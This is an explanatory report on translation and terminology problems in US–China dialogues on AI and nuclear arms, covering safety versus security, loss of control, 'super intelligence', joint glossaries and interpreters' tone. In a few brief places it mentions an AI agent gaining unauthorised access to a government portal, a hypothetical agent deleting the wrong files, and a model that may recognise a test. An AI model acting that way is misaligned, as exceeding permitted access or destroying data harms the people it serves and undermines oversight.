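Jack Shanahan described to DefenseScoop a mix-up in which an American "system" became a Chinese "platform". The confusion came from how people used the words. Both have standard Chinese equivalents, *xitong* (系统) for "system" and *pingtai* (平台) for "platform", so an interpreter could in principle always match them up.

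The CISS glossary fits this account. One of its headings is "Intelligent/Autonomous Platforms (Systems)", as if "platform" and "system" were interchangeable. Yet CISS defines an unmanned combat platform as one type of weapon system, and a weapons system as a set of related weapons and equipment that work together. But an "unmanned system" can be a single machine with nobody on board. A drone by itself could therefore be a platform or a system, while a drone with its control station and data link would only be a system.

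Shanahan did not say which sentences caused trouble, but a likely example comes from the group's agenda. The participants wanted rules for what happens after an accident, and the other American whom DefenseScoop interviewed hoped that a country would keep the weapon involved out of the field until it had fixed the cause. Suppose the two sides agree to withdraw the "system" after an accident, and a software fault then makes one Chinese drone attack the wrong aircraft. If the Americans mean everything that runs the faulty software but the Chinese side means the platform, the Americans expect China to ground perhaps 200 drones and China grounds one. The other 199 keep flying with the same fault, and each side believes it has understood the agreement correctly.

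An interpreter with no military background would have no reason to interrupt here.

### Alignment, agents and loss of control

New technical terms often lack an agreed translation at first, though many settle within a few years. "Alignment", the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, is now usually translated as *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line up". The Chinese title of the statement that the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Shanghai in July 2025 uses this word. But employees of Chinese technology companies also say *duiqi* when they want everyone in a meeting to have the same understanding. An official who is new to the subject could take a call for more *duiqi* as a call for closer coordination between the two countries. "Alignment" has the same double meaning in English, so the interpreter may not notice the misunderstanding.

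An "agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. China's State Council used the term *zhinengti* (智能体, literally "intelligent body") in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. An older rendering, *daili* (代理), suggests a representative acting for somebody else. If an American asks whom an agent acts for, translating "agent" as *zhinengti* may lose the link between the word and the question.

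"Agent" causes another problem in talks about AI and chemical or biological weapons, which the Track II group planned to take up. In that field an agent can also be a poison or a germ, and Chinese has a different word for this meaning (*zhanji*, 战剂, for agents used in warfare). "We need to know what this agent can do" could be about software or about anthrax. An interpreter who has followed the discussion will usually get this right, but one who has just taken over from a colleague could easily get it wrong.

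"Loss of control" is translated as *shikong* (失控), a term that China's cybersecurity standards committee used in September 2025 in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The translation is well established, but the concept is vague in both languages. *Shikong* can also describe a skidding car or an unruly crowd, and like the English phrase, it doesn't specify whether the loss of control is temporary or permanent. Even with an accurate translation, participants still have to say how serious a situation must be before the term applies.

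### Super intelligence

The announcements of September 2026 show what can happen when one government renames the whole subject. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) is the Chinese list of eight outcomes from Xi's state visit, and the AI dialogue is number seven. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement together with an English version from China's State Council. The three texts match almost phrase by phrase:

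| White House | State Council, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 |
| "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 |
| "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 |
| "channel for SI incidents" | "channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 |

The close match suggests that both sides worked from a common draft and each put in its own name for the technology. They also differed slightly on the date.

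According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". A reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about this on 26 September, and Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, reprinted the answer as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). In it, the spokesperson says that China "尊重美方的提法", or respects the American *tifa*. A *tifa* is a set way of phrasing something, and Chinese officials choose theirs carefully. The spokesperson did not say that China would use the American one, and kept using *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

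Three days later Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "Era of Super Intelligence" explains. An interpreter for American officials can therefore expect to hear the new term often. Its literal Chinese rendering is *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). Sputnik's *白宫* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency, used this rendering when referring to the dialogue, the risks and the incidents.

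*Chaoji zhineng* is already the usual Chinese term for superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and it is the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A Chinese AI researcher would take a channel for *chaoji zhineng* incidents to be for accidents with such machines. The channel might never carry a message about today's chatbots and agents, although the White House apparently meant it to cover AI in general.

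English has the same problem, and it is worse in speech because listeners can't hear the space in "super intelligence". The space can disappear in writing too. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) printed the term as one word, "superintelligence", when it reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in New York before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent also talked about what would be needed "as SI advances". Translated literally into Chinese, this would imply that superintelligence already exists and is progressing.

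The abbreviation SI is also ambiguous. In the CISS glossary, it stands for swarm intelligence, in which many simple units accomplish a complex task together. Context will usually make the speaker's meaning clear. But in a meeting on military AI, where drone swarms are a normal topic, "SI incident" on a slide could confuse the people who wrote the glossary. They include Xiao Qian of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and two professors from China's National University of Defense Technology.

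Chinese journalists have mostly not adopted the American name, "superintelligence", as their own. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) put *chaoji zhineng* (superintelligence) in quotation marks when reporting Bessent's speech, then switched to "AI风险" (AI risks) in the same sentence. In late November, Caixin still called the talks the China–US *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) dialogue.

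### What the interpreter can do with an ambiguous term

An interpreter who hears *anquan* can choose "safety" or "security" from the context. This is the fastest option and often the only realistic one in a booth. If the guess is wrong, listeners don't know there was a choice, and the error may last for the rest of the session because the interpreter will probably keep using the same word.

An interpreter can avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by translating *anquan* as "safety and security". At 150 words a minute, the two extra words would add only 32 seconds to an hour in which *anquan* came up 40 times. The larger problem is that the speaker may have meant only one of the two. An American who hears that China wants "safety and security assessments" may object to the security part when the Chinese speaker meant only safety.

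Keeping the original word works well when the listeners know it. An interpreter can say "AGI" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and most Chinese AI experts will follow. Few Americans know *anquan*, so someone would have to explain it at the start of the dialogue, and people can learn only a handful of words like this. Keeping "SI" for superintelligence in Chinese is risky because listeners may think it means swarm intelligence.

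Asking the speaker gives the most reliable answer. In consecutive mode, the interpreter can ask, "Does the speaker mean protection from accidents or from attackers?", which takes perhaps 15 seconds. An interpreter in a booth would have to interrupt the meeting, or pass a note to the chair and keep guessing while waiting for an answer. The question can also be unwelcome, because a speaker may have left the term vague on purpose, and an official reading an approved text may have no authority to make it more precise.

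It seems best for the interpreter to ask beforehand about the few words a talk depends on, choose a meaning from context during ordinary discussion, and interrupt only when a side is about to commit to something. The interpreter should also tell listeners once, early on, that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so they can ask which is meant.

"Super intelligence" is harder to translate because the American choice of words is political. The literal translation, *chaoji zhineng*, gives many listeners the wrong idea. *Rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") conveys what the official is talking about but hides the new name. A reasonable compromise is to say "*rengong zhineng*, which the American side calls *chaoji zhineng*" the first time and *rengong zhineng* alone after that. The interpreter should avoid *suowei* (所谓, "so-called"), which often sounds dismissive.

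Interpreters should translate a Chinese official's *rengong zhineng* as "AI". Translating it as "super intelligence" would make it sound as though China had adopted the American term.

### Chinese policy in English translation

Translators of written documents have more time than interpreters, but their choices reach many more people. A sentence in China's 2017 national AI plan shows how the subtle mistranslations that Guest and colleagues warned about can arise. The plan set a goal for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no "a" or "the", and *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "major" or "main". The phrase could therefore mean "a major AI innovation centre of the world" or, as a widely used English translation has it, "the world's primary AI innovation center", which is more useful to anyone who wants to warn about Chinese dominance.

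However, the same sentence calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. The plan is ambitious in either translation, so the choice of article can explain only a small part of American alarm.

Two English reports translate *tifa* differently in the Foreign Ministry's reply of 26 September 2026. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China respects the Americans' "choice of the term", while ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that China "respects the U.S. formulation". Both are fair translations.

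The end of the reply was reported less accurately. The spokesperson said that the parties can (可以) strengthen exchanges, discuss the matter in depth and seek consensus in light of the latest developments. ChinaTechNews quoted this correctly, but introduced it by writing that international partners "should adjust to emerging realities". That sounds as if China wanted other countries to accept the new name, which the spokesperson never suggested.

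Translation can also change dates. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which Sputnik translated as 2026年11月前. Most Chinese readers would understand that as before November, but the Chinese government had said the exchange would be in November. On 1 November, anyone relying on Sputnik would have started to wonder whether the deadline had been missed. None of these examples shows that a translation changed a government's decision, which would be hard to establish without knowing what officials read and how they used it.

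### Is the dispute about words or substance?

A sceptic could object that this overstates the role of language. Governments employ skilled translators, and the officials who negotiated the September announcement surely knew what "super intelligence" referred to and chose different names deliberately. The two sides are also divided by much that has nothing to do with translation. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese official who wants common international rules may understand that sentence perfectly and still disagree with it.

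This objection is largely right about official talks, where both sides prepare their wording. It is weaker for live technical discussions, where a physicist may say "system" 30 times without thinking about the word.

To tell whether a dispute is about wording or substance, the facilitator can ban the disputed word, describe a concrete case in plain language, and ask each side what should happen. If they give the same answer, they were probably arguing about the word. If they still disagree, the dispute is about substance. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a similar test for debates in philosophy.

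Lethal autonomous weapons are one example. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. China's 2022 paper, as CISS summarises it, limits the label "unacceptable" to weapons with at least five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them after activation. A drone that picks its own target but that an operator can call back is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but not unacceptable by China's. If the facilitator asks whether countries should ban this drone, both sides might say no. An American who had heard that China wanted to ban autonomous weapons would then learn that the proposed ban was much narrower than it sounded.

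Unless the Chinese official was joking, the argument over a "75% safety level" was a disagreement about how much risk to accept rather than a misunderstanding of the term. The Americans had already restated the figure in plain terms by asking whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, and he defended it.

The incident channel has not yet faced such a test in public. Stan points out that the White House did not define "incident", and the Chinese announcement does not define it either. Discussing a real case would help. In June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The two sides could ask whether the United States should report something like that to China, and how soon. If they agreed, the choice between "AI" and "SI" on the form would matter much less.

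The same approach would clarify the understanding the leaders reached in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese experts at CISS take "meaningful human control" to require human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike. A facilitator could ask whether a person must approve every strike or only the start of the operation.

The test has limits. Officials often refuse to answer hypothetical questions, and the two sides may agree on one case but differ on the next, so it is better to try several. The interpreter can also mistranslate the descriptions. And the test doesn't help when governments disagree over what to call the dialogue itself, because it bans the word in dispute.

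## Can a glossary settle the terms before the meeting?

A glossary lets a small group spend months working on terms that participants would otherwise argue about in the meeting. American and Chinese nuclear experts tried this before AI experts did, and their experience suggests that a glossary can settle most technical terms but few of the contested ones.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

In 2004, American and Chinese experts began a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, usually meeting twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. Santoro and Gromoll both took part in many of the rounds, and Santoro helped to organise them. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), they recall that the two sides soon found they understood some basic concepts differently.

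"Deterrence" was one of these concepts. The Americans used it to mean discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, but to the Chinese it suggested blackmail, or using threats to make somebody act against their will. When an American said they wanted to "strengthen deterrence", the Chinese participants looked alarmed. The usual Chinese word, *weishe* (威慑), combines a character for might with one for frightening people, which may be part of the reason.

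"Strategic stability" caused similar trouble. American nuclear experts generally use it for a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. The Chinese participants thought it referred to relations between the two countries as a whole, including the global distribution of power, so they wondered whether Americans who wanted strategic stability were trying to stop China's rise.

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the two sides needed about four to five years to reach a common understanding of such concepts. At two meetings a year, that is eight to ten meetings. A better interpreter could not have saved much of this time, because *weishe* is the standard translation of "deterrence". But the estimate comes from two American participants, who also say the two sides took three to five years to trust each other enough to speak frankly. Some of the delay probably came from caution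 rather than vocabulary.

### The joint glossary of 2008

The Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had been discussing nuclear arms control for almost 20 years. In the preface to their *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), they write that bilingual participants and interpreters had helped their discussions, but that people still understood the same terms differently. In April 2006 they decided that a joint glossary was feasible.

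The Chinese side drew up the first list of terms. The two working groups exchanged many e-mails and met in September 2006 and March 2007. Sixteen outside experts, six American and ten Chinese, reviewed the draft, and the groups agreed on the final text in November 2007. The process took about 19 months. Most of the people who wrote the glossary were scientists, and several of the Chinese members came from institutes that design China's nuclear weapons.

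They handled the terms in three ways:

- Most terms had an obvious counterpart in the other language, so the groups simply paired them.
- Some terms had one meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other. The groups agreed on a definition and printed it in both languages.
- Some terms had several meanings even within one language, for example one among soldiers and another among diplomats. The groups usually agreed on a single translation and then listed the different meanings.

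The glossary takes its definitions from international documents where possible, then from government documents, then from respected reference works. It has about 1,000 terms, and according to the National Academies, the plan was to define about 100 of them. It is therefore mostly a list of translations, which suits interpreters well. An interpreter who hears "reentry vehicle" needs the Chinese term and has no time for a definition.

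Gregory Kulacki, in *Chickens Talking With Ducks* (2011), considers "limited deterrence" the most important concept that the groups could not agree how to define. An American member of the glossary team had found the term in Chinese military texts and concluded that China might be preparing to fight and win a nuclear war by striking the enemy's forces. Under "minimal deterrence", China would instead retaliate against targets such as cities. The Chinese members replied that the texts were not authoritative and that the American definition did not describe Chinese policy. The dispute was about what China intended to do with its weapons, and the Chinese members would have conceded it by accepting the definition.

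Kulacki also found a problem with a term the two sides had agreed on. The glossary gives *weishe* for "deterrence", as China's civilian nuclear experts do. But the training materials of the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was then called, used *weishe* for coercion and another word, *ezhi* (遏制), for deterrence. An interpreter therefore needs to know who is speaking, because one who relied on the glossary alone would have mistranslated a missile officer who used the words this way. Officers from the missile force did later speak at the Track 1.5 dialogue, so this could have come up in practice. *Ezhi* can also be misunderstood, because it is the usual Chinese word for "containment", which Beijing accuses Washington of pursuing against China.

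It is hard to tell how much the 2008 glossary helped. Three years later, Kulacki wrote that the official and unofficial nuclear talks were still stuck on their first topic, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He blamed this partly on misunderstanding, but the two governments also had different policies, and a glossary could not change those.

### The glossary of the five nuclear powers

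The National Academies credit the 2008 project with leading to a glossary by the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) cites an interview with an official from one of these governments who traced the idea to arms control negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both may have contributed. China coordinated the work, and the five governments published the first edition in 2015.

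Some countries without nuclear weapons complained that the five powers had borrowed definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary about disarmament. The official replied that when five rival governments accept an existing definition, they reaffirm the earlier work. That is a fair defence of the borrowed entries, but it doesn't explain why the disarmament vocabulary was left out. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports that Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua, listed several important concepts missing from the glossary, including "arms race", "threat" and the difference between deterrence and compellence.

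Li's explanation of "threat" shows what a glossary entry could have achieved. In his account, Americans call a country a threat if it has both the ability and the intention to harm the United States. The Chinese think in terms of security challenges, which include any potentially dangerous situation, regardless of intent. An American who assures the Chinese side that a new warhead is aimed at North Korea and poses no threat to China is talking about intentions, so the Chinese may understand every word and still regard the warhead as a danger.

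The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), followed two more years of work. Its section on strategic policy has only three entries, and neither "deterrence" nor "strategic stability" is among them. The working group decided by consensus, so any of the five governments could block a definition. According to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status and the terms may mean something else in other contexts.

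However, the five powers did settle on separate Chinese terms for "safety" and "security", a distinction that still troubles AI experts. They use *he anquan* (核安全) for nuclear safety and *he anbao* (核安保) for nuclear security, whereas the Chinese title of the 2008 glossary still used *anquan* for "security". Interpreters at an AI dialogue could borrow *anbao* if both sides agreed beforehand, although in everyday Chinese the word suggests security guards.

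### Why the AI experts wrote two lists

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had the same difficulty early on. Xiao Qian said in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the five powers' example had encouraged the participants, because if governments could agree on such sensitive terms after ten years, American and Chinese AI experts might manage a joint glossary too.

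The two sides have so far published parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the terms for itself. According to the introduction to the American list, published by Brookings (2024), the purpose is to understand precisely what the other side means. The American experts took many definitions from government publications but stress that none of their entries is official.

Both sides published their first lists in August 2024. In February 2025 they met in Munich, proposed 20 terms on AI risk and then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its list on 15 March. On 20 January 2026 it added one more, evidently "loss of control", which is also the subject of the Chinese experts' second instalment.

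Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said in the webinar that the experts were looking for consensus definitions of terms such as "meaningful human control" and also wanted to learn how each country's technological traditions, security culture and view of risk had shaped its own definitions. Interpreters can use these differences to anticipate where a correct translation may still mislead.

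### What the entries would tell an interpreter

The entries below, shortened here, show four kinds of difference.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input | The entry separates "acceptable" weapons from "unacceptable" ones |
| Meaningful human control | People make informed decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have been trained to control | People confirm at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before a strike |
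| Decision point | A point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision | The closest concept is the process by which a commander reaches a decision |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the AI system | The system does not operate as people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The American entry on autonomous weapons describes a type of machine, while the Chinese one is mainly a proposal for regulating such machines. CISS, which wrote the Chinese list, quotes its government's position that countries should prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An interpreter who falls behind might be tempted to drop "unacceptable", since "autonomous weapons" seems to carry the meaning. Interpreters should never cut this adjective to save time, because the Americans would then hear China proposing to ban all autonomous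 weapons.

The American and Chinese definitions of meaningful human control also lead to different results. Suppose an officer studies an enemy airfield, checks that attacking it would be lawful, and launches a well-tested weapon that loses contact and picks out the aircraft by itself. This could satisfy the American definition, but not the Chinese one if nobody confirms the target just before the strike. An officer who has two seconds to press "confirm" before each strike might satisfy the Chinese definition but not the American requirement for an informed decision. The interpreter should therefore translate "confirm" exactly rather than replace it with "supervise".

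CISS notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China. The Pentagon doesn't use it as its official standard either. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When an American official says "judgment", the interpreter should choose *panduan* (判断) rather than *kongzhi* (控制, control), even if everyone else has been talking about control.

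"Decision point" has no exact Chinese equivalent in the CISS list. If an American says that a human must be involved at every decision point and the interpreter translates this as "involved in decision-making", listeners might think one human decision at the start is enough. It is safer, though longer, to say that a human must be involved every time a commander has to make a key decision.

The Chinese definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*) is broader than the American one. If a company's AI agent starts deleting the wrong files and an engineer stops it within ten seconds, the agent has failed to operate as intended, so the Chinese definition covers the incident. The American one probably does not, because the engineer could still direct the system. The two sides would disagree about whether to report such an incident even if the interpreter made no mistake.

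The Chinese entry also covers something most Americans would call misuse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) includes losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, for example when terrorists use AI to learn how to make them. In that case, the AI may be obeying its user perfectly. An interpreter who hears *shikong* should therefore always say what people have lost control of, and ask the speaker if it isn't clear.

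Other American entries set numerical thresholds. One defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Twenty percent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. An American who calls a cyberattack "catastrophic" in casual conversation almost certainly doesn't have these numbers in mind. The interpreter cannot tell from the word alone whether a speaker is using the glossary's definition, so speakers should say when they are.

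The American list also defines "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. If a Chinese participant suspects the term is really about holding China back, an American can now point to a published definition. That might shorten a discussion that took the nuclear experts years, although a suspicious listener may not believe the definition.

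### Why "nuclear failsafe" has no agreed translation

Agreeing on a translation can be difficult even when nobody disputes the concept. "Nuclear failsafe" refers to measures that prevent the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Zhu Junwei, in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”*, wanted a standard Chinese term so that experts could discuss the subject more easily and eventually pass it on to officials. Zhu collected 17 suggestions from Chinese scholars, including these:

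| Suggestion | Meaning | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| *he guzhang anquan* (核故障安全) | Safety in case of a nuclear malfunction | *Guzhang* normally means a fault in a machine, but the measures also deal with human error and bad policy |
| *fang yiwai fashe* (防意外发射) | Preventing accidental launch | This is only part of the concept |
| *duochong anquan zhuangzhi* (多重安全装置) | Multiple safety devices | Failsafe consists of measures, not just devices |
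| *hewuqi shigu houguo guanli* (核武器事故后果管理) | Managing the consequences of nuclear weapon accidents | The main aim is to prevent accidents |
| *zongshen fangyu* (纵深防御) | Defence in depth | Nuclear power engineers borrowed this from military strategy, so using it for weapons again could cause confusion |

Zhu judged the suggestions by four criteria. A translation should be accurate, have only one meaning, be easy to read and understand, and be transparent, so that a reader can work out the original English term from it. If the criteria conflict, accuracy comes first. Zhu also accepts a widely used term as correct.

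None of the suggestions met all four criteria. *He guzhang anquan* is the most transparent, because it translates "fail" and "safe" separately. China's national terminology committee approved *guzhang anquan* for "failsafe" in 2003, but in fields such as aerospace, where the failures are mostly technical. Scholars who started from the concept produced fuller descriptions, but a reader would struggle to get from "a system for preventing nuclear weapon accidents" back to "failsafe". Zhu did not choose one and proposed further discussion, perhaps with Japanese and Korean scholars, to find a term in Chinese characters that would suit all three countries.

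Two of the suggestions contain *shikong*, the word AI experts use for loss of control. In a discussion of AI in nuclear command systems, *he shikong anquan* (核失控安全) could sound like a reference to an AI system escaping human control. A translation that works in one field can therefore cause trouble in discussions that span two, as many US–China discussions on military AI do.

An interpreter preparing for a meeting cannot wait for scholars in three countries to agree on a term, but a two-day meeting only needs a label that everyone in the room understands. The interpreter could describe the concept in Chinese the first time, add the English word "failsafe", and use the English word from then on. A clumsy label does little harm if both sides have agreed to it, because it is temporary and won't confuse people for years, as a bad permanent term could.

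### Joint or parallel?

A joint glossary is easier for an interpreter to use because it gives one approved equivalent for each term, so two interpreters in the same booth will use the same word. But both sides have to accept every entry, so they may leave out the terms that cause the most trouble, as the five nuclear powers did.

Parallel glossaries avoid this problem because each side can define a word without the other's permission. The Chinese experts could state that their literature had no established definition of "loss of control" in AI and then propose one. But two separate definitions do not give interpreters a translation. The American list is in English, so an interpreter has to translate an American definition before explaining it to the Chinese side.

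People also tend to talk about parallel glossaries as if the two sides had agreed on them. In the webinar, Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, called the lists "a common glossary" and credited them with the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. The lists had come out less than three months earlier, and Forrest offered no evidence that either president's advisers had used them. A participant who believes the two sides share a definition may be less likely to ask what the other side means.

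The most useful glossary for interpreters would give agreed Chinese and English equivalents for every term, and each side's own definition wherever the meanings differ. The 2008 glossary came close to this in its entries for terms with several meanings. The AI experts could start with the terms they have already defined separately, since they would only need to agree on translations.

### What a glossary leaves to the interpreter

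An interpreter in a booth has only a few seconds to find a word, which limits the use of even an excellent written glossary. The American definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" is about 80 words long and takes half a minute to say. The interpreter can use it to understand the concept beforehand, but not during the discussion. A short list of equivalents that the interpreter has practised saying is more useful in the booth.

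AI vocabulary also changes faster than the glossaries. The American list defines "neural networks" and "deep learning" but has no entry for "large language model", "AI agent" or "alignment", although its definition of "loss of control" mentions misalignment. In the ten months after March 2025, the American experts added a single term. Eight months later, the US government switched to "super intelligence". Busy experts who meet a few times a year cannot reasonably keep up, so each meeting needs its own term list.

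### How interpreters can prepare

The organisers can close part of the gap by sending papers early. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the webinar that the two teams exchanged memos before the first rounds. He thought the most useful ones set out how each side believed AI systems could fail. The experts used these memos to prepare, but they would also help interpreters, because they show which words each side uses when it has time to choose them.

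The interpreters can then compile a term list from the memos, slides and glossaries. Software can produce a first draft, but an expert from each side should check it. For a meeting on military AI, part of the list might look like this:

| English | Chinese | Note for the booth |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | *weishe* (威慑) | Check with missile officers, who may use it for coercion |
| Human judgment | *panduan* (判断) | Do not change to "control" |
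| Decision point | No exact equivalent | Say "every time the commander has to make a key decision" |
| Loss of control | *shikong* (失控) | Always include what people have lost control of |
| Nuclear failsafe | "Failsafe", in English | Explain in Chinese the first time |

The notes in a glossary matter at least as much as the translations. An experienced interpreter knows *shikong* but may not know that the two sides disagree about what it covers. Thirty or forty terms are probably enough for a day, because nobody can look through 1,000 entries while listening to a speaker.

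A briefing with each speaker can clarify words the documents leave unclear. Ten minutes with each of 12 speakers takes two hours, or one hour if two interpreters split the speakers and then compare notes. Speakers who have only five minutes should spend them on the words they expect the other side to dispute.

Nobody seems to have measured how much preparing a glossary improves interpreting at US–China dialogues, so this is practical advice rather than a tested method. Preparing one costs little compared with flying two delegations to Munich. The glossary will still be incomplete when the meeting starts, so the interpreters should use the breaks to add new terms and ask the speakers about any they were unsure of.

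## How does the interpreter change the tone?

An interpreter can translate every technical term correctly and still change the tone, which listeners use to judge how certain a speaker is, how badly the speaker wants something, and whether an objection is friendly. For example, both sides can agree on what "loss of control" means but misjudge how worried the other side is about it.

### What tone consists of

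Much of a speaker's tone is in small words, including hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" that leave room for doubt. In a scientific discussion, hedges are also part of the claim. Dropping "may" from "The model may have recognised the test" presents a suspicion as a finding.

Other small words show how strong an obligation is. The Chinese word *yao* (要) can mean "need to", "should" or "will". If a Chinese expert says 双方要共享测试结果 (*shuangfang yao gongxiang ceshi jieguo*), the interpreter has to choose between "the two sides should share test results", which is a proposal, and "the two sides will share test results", which sounds like a promise.

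Forms of address don't match either. Chinese has an ordinary "you" (*ni*, 你) and a polite one (*nin*, 您), while English has only one. An American who calls a senior Chinese scientist by their first name may seem friendly in English and rude in Chinese, so the interpreter may add "Professor" without saying so.

Chinese speakers also often leave out the subject of a sentence. "认为应该加强测试" (*renwei yinggai jiaqiang ceshi*) means that somebody thinks testing should be stricter. In English, the interpreter has to say who. "I think", "we think" and "China thinks" mean very different things in a Track II meeting, where people are supposed to speak only for themselves.

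Changes in directness, humour, pace and voice are harder to identify. A listener with a headset hears the interpreter's voice, which may be calm when the speaker is angry, and gets a joke several seconds after people who understand the original. Interpreters sometimes add words to convey the speaker's tone of voice. Pan and Wang (2021), in *Is interpreting of China's political discourse becoming more target-oriented?*, describe a Chinese premier who drew out the word for "substantially" and pointed at the table while talking about trade with Russia. The interpreter added "actually" to the English to convey the emphasis.

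### One concern in three Chinese versions

Suppose an American researcher says, "We have some concerns about how you ran this evaluation, and it might be worth running it again." The interpreter could stay close to this, weaken it or strengthen it:

| Version | Chinese | Meaning | Reply it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 我们对这次评估的做法有些担心，也许值得再做一次 | We are somewhat worried about how you did this evaluation, and it may be worth doing again | "Which part worries you?" |
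| Weaker | 我们对这次评估有个小问题，有机会可以再看看 | We have a small question about this evaluation, and could take another look some time | "Thank you, we will bear that in mind." |
| Stronger | 我们对这次评估表示严重关切，你们必须重做 | We express serious concern about this evaluation, and you must redo it | "Our evaluation met our national standards." |

If the interpreter uses the weaker version, the American may think the Chinese side has agreed to repeat the test, and find out months later that nobody repeated it. The stronger version contains *yanzhong guanqie* (严重关切), a phrase governments use when they protest. The Chinese researchers would defend themselves, and the Americans might wonder what they were hiding. An interpreter who usually works for diplomats could easily make this mistake, because *guanqie* is the standard diplomatic word for "concern".

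Even a close translation can mislead. An American who mentions "some concerns" about results may mean that they are worthless. A Chinese listener may take the polite wording at face value, and the interpreter cannot know how worried the speaker is.

### Politeness in court

The best-known experiments on interpreters and politeness come from American courts. Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, studied how listeners react to witnesses who testify in Spanish through an English interpreter. Interpreters often make such witnesses sound more polite than they were, for example by translating "No" as "No, sir". According to teaching material from the Open University, mock jurors took a more favourable view of witnesses whose interpreted testimony included "sir" or "ma'am", and of those whose interpreters used more formal English than the original Spanish.

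Interpreters' habit of changing the tone also appears outside experiments. Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on more than 100 hours of recordings from actual proceedings, as well as tests on mock jurors.

The effect is probably weaker among scientists who already know each other, but a first meeting with an unfamiliar official is closer to the jurors' situation. In such a meeting, an interpreter's abrupt English could make a Chinese participant seem less trustworthy, regardless of what the participant said.

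### Softening and strengthening at Chinese press conferences

The largest body of research on tone in Chinese–English interpreting concerns the Chinese premier's annual press conference. Journalists question the premier, and a Foreign Ministry interpreter interprets the questions and answers consecutively.

Xu and Liang (2023), in *Negotiating intersubjectivity by interpersonal and appraisal shifts*, compared originals and renderings at six of these events from 2016 to 2021. They found 111 places where the interpreter had changed the evaluation of the Chinese government in a journalist's question. The interpreter softened something negative in 71 of them and strengthened something positive in 31, so 92% of the changes favoured the government. At about a dozen questions per event, the 111 changes come to roughly three for every two questions.

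A French journalist said in 2017 that "a large number of European businesses complain" about the European Union's trade deficit with China. The interpreter changed this to "some" businesses complaining "somewhat", and added a sentence attributing the figures to the EU, which Xu and Liang read as an attempt to cast doubt on them. Interpreters also changed the tone of Chinese journalists' questions. When *China Daily* asked in 2020 how the government would "contain" a wave of job losses, the interpreter said "avert", as if the losses had not yet happened.

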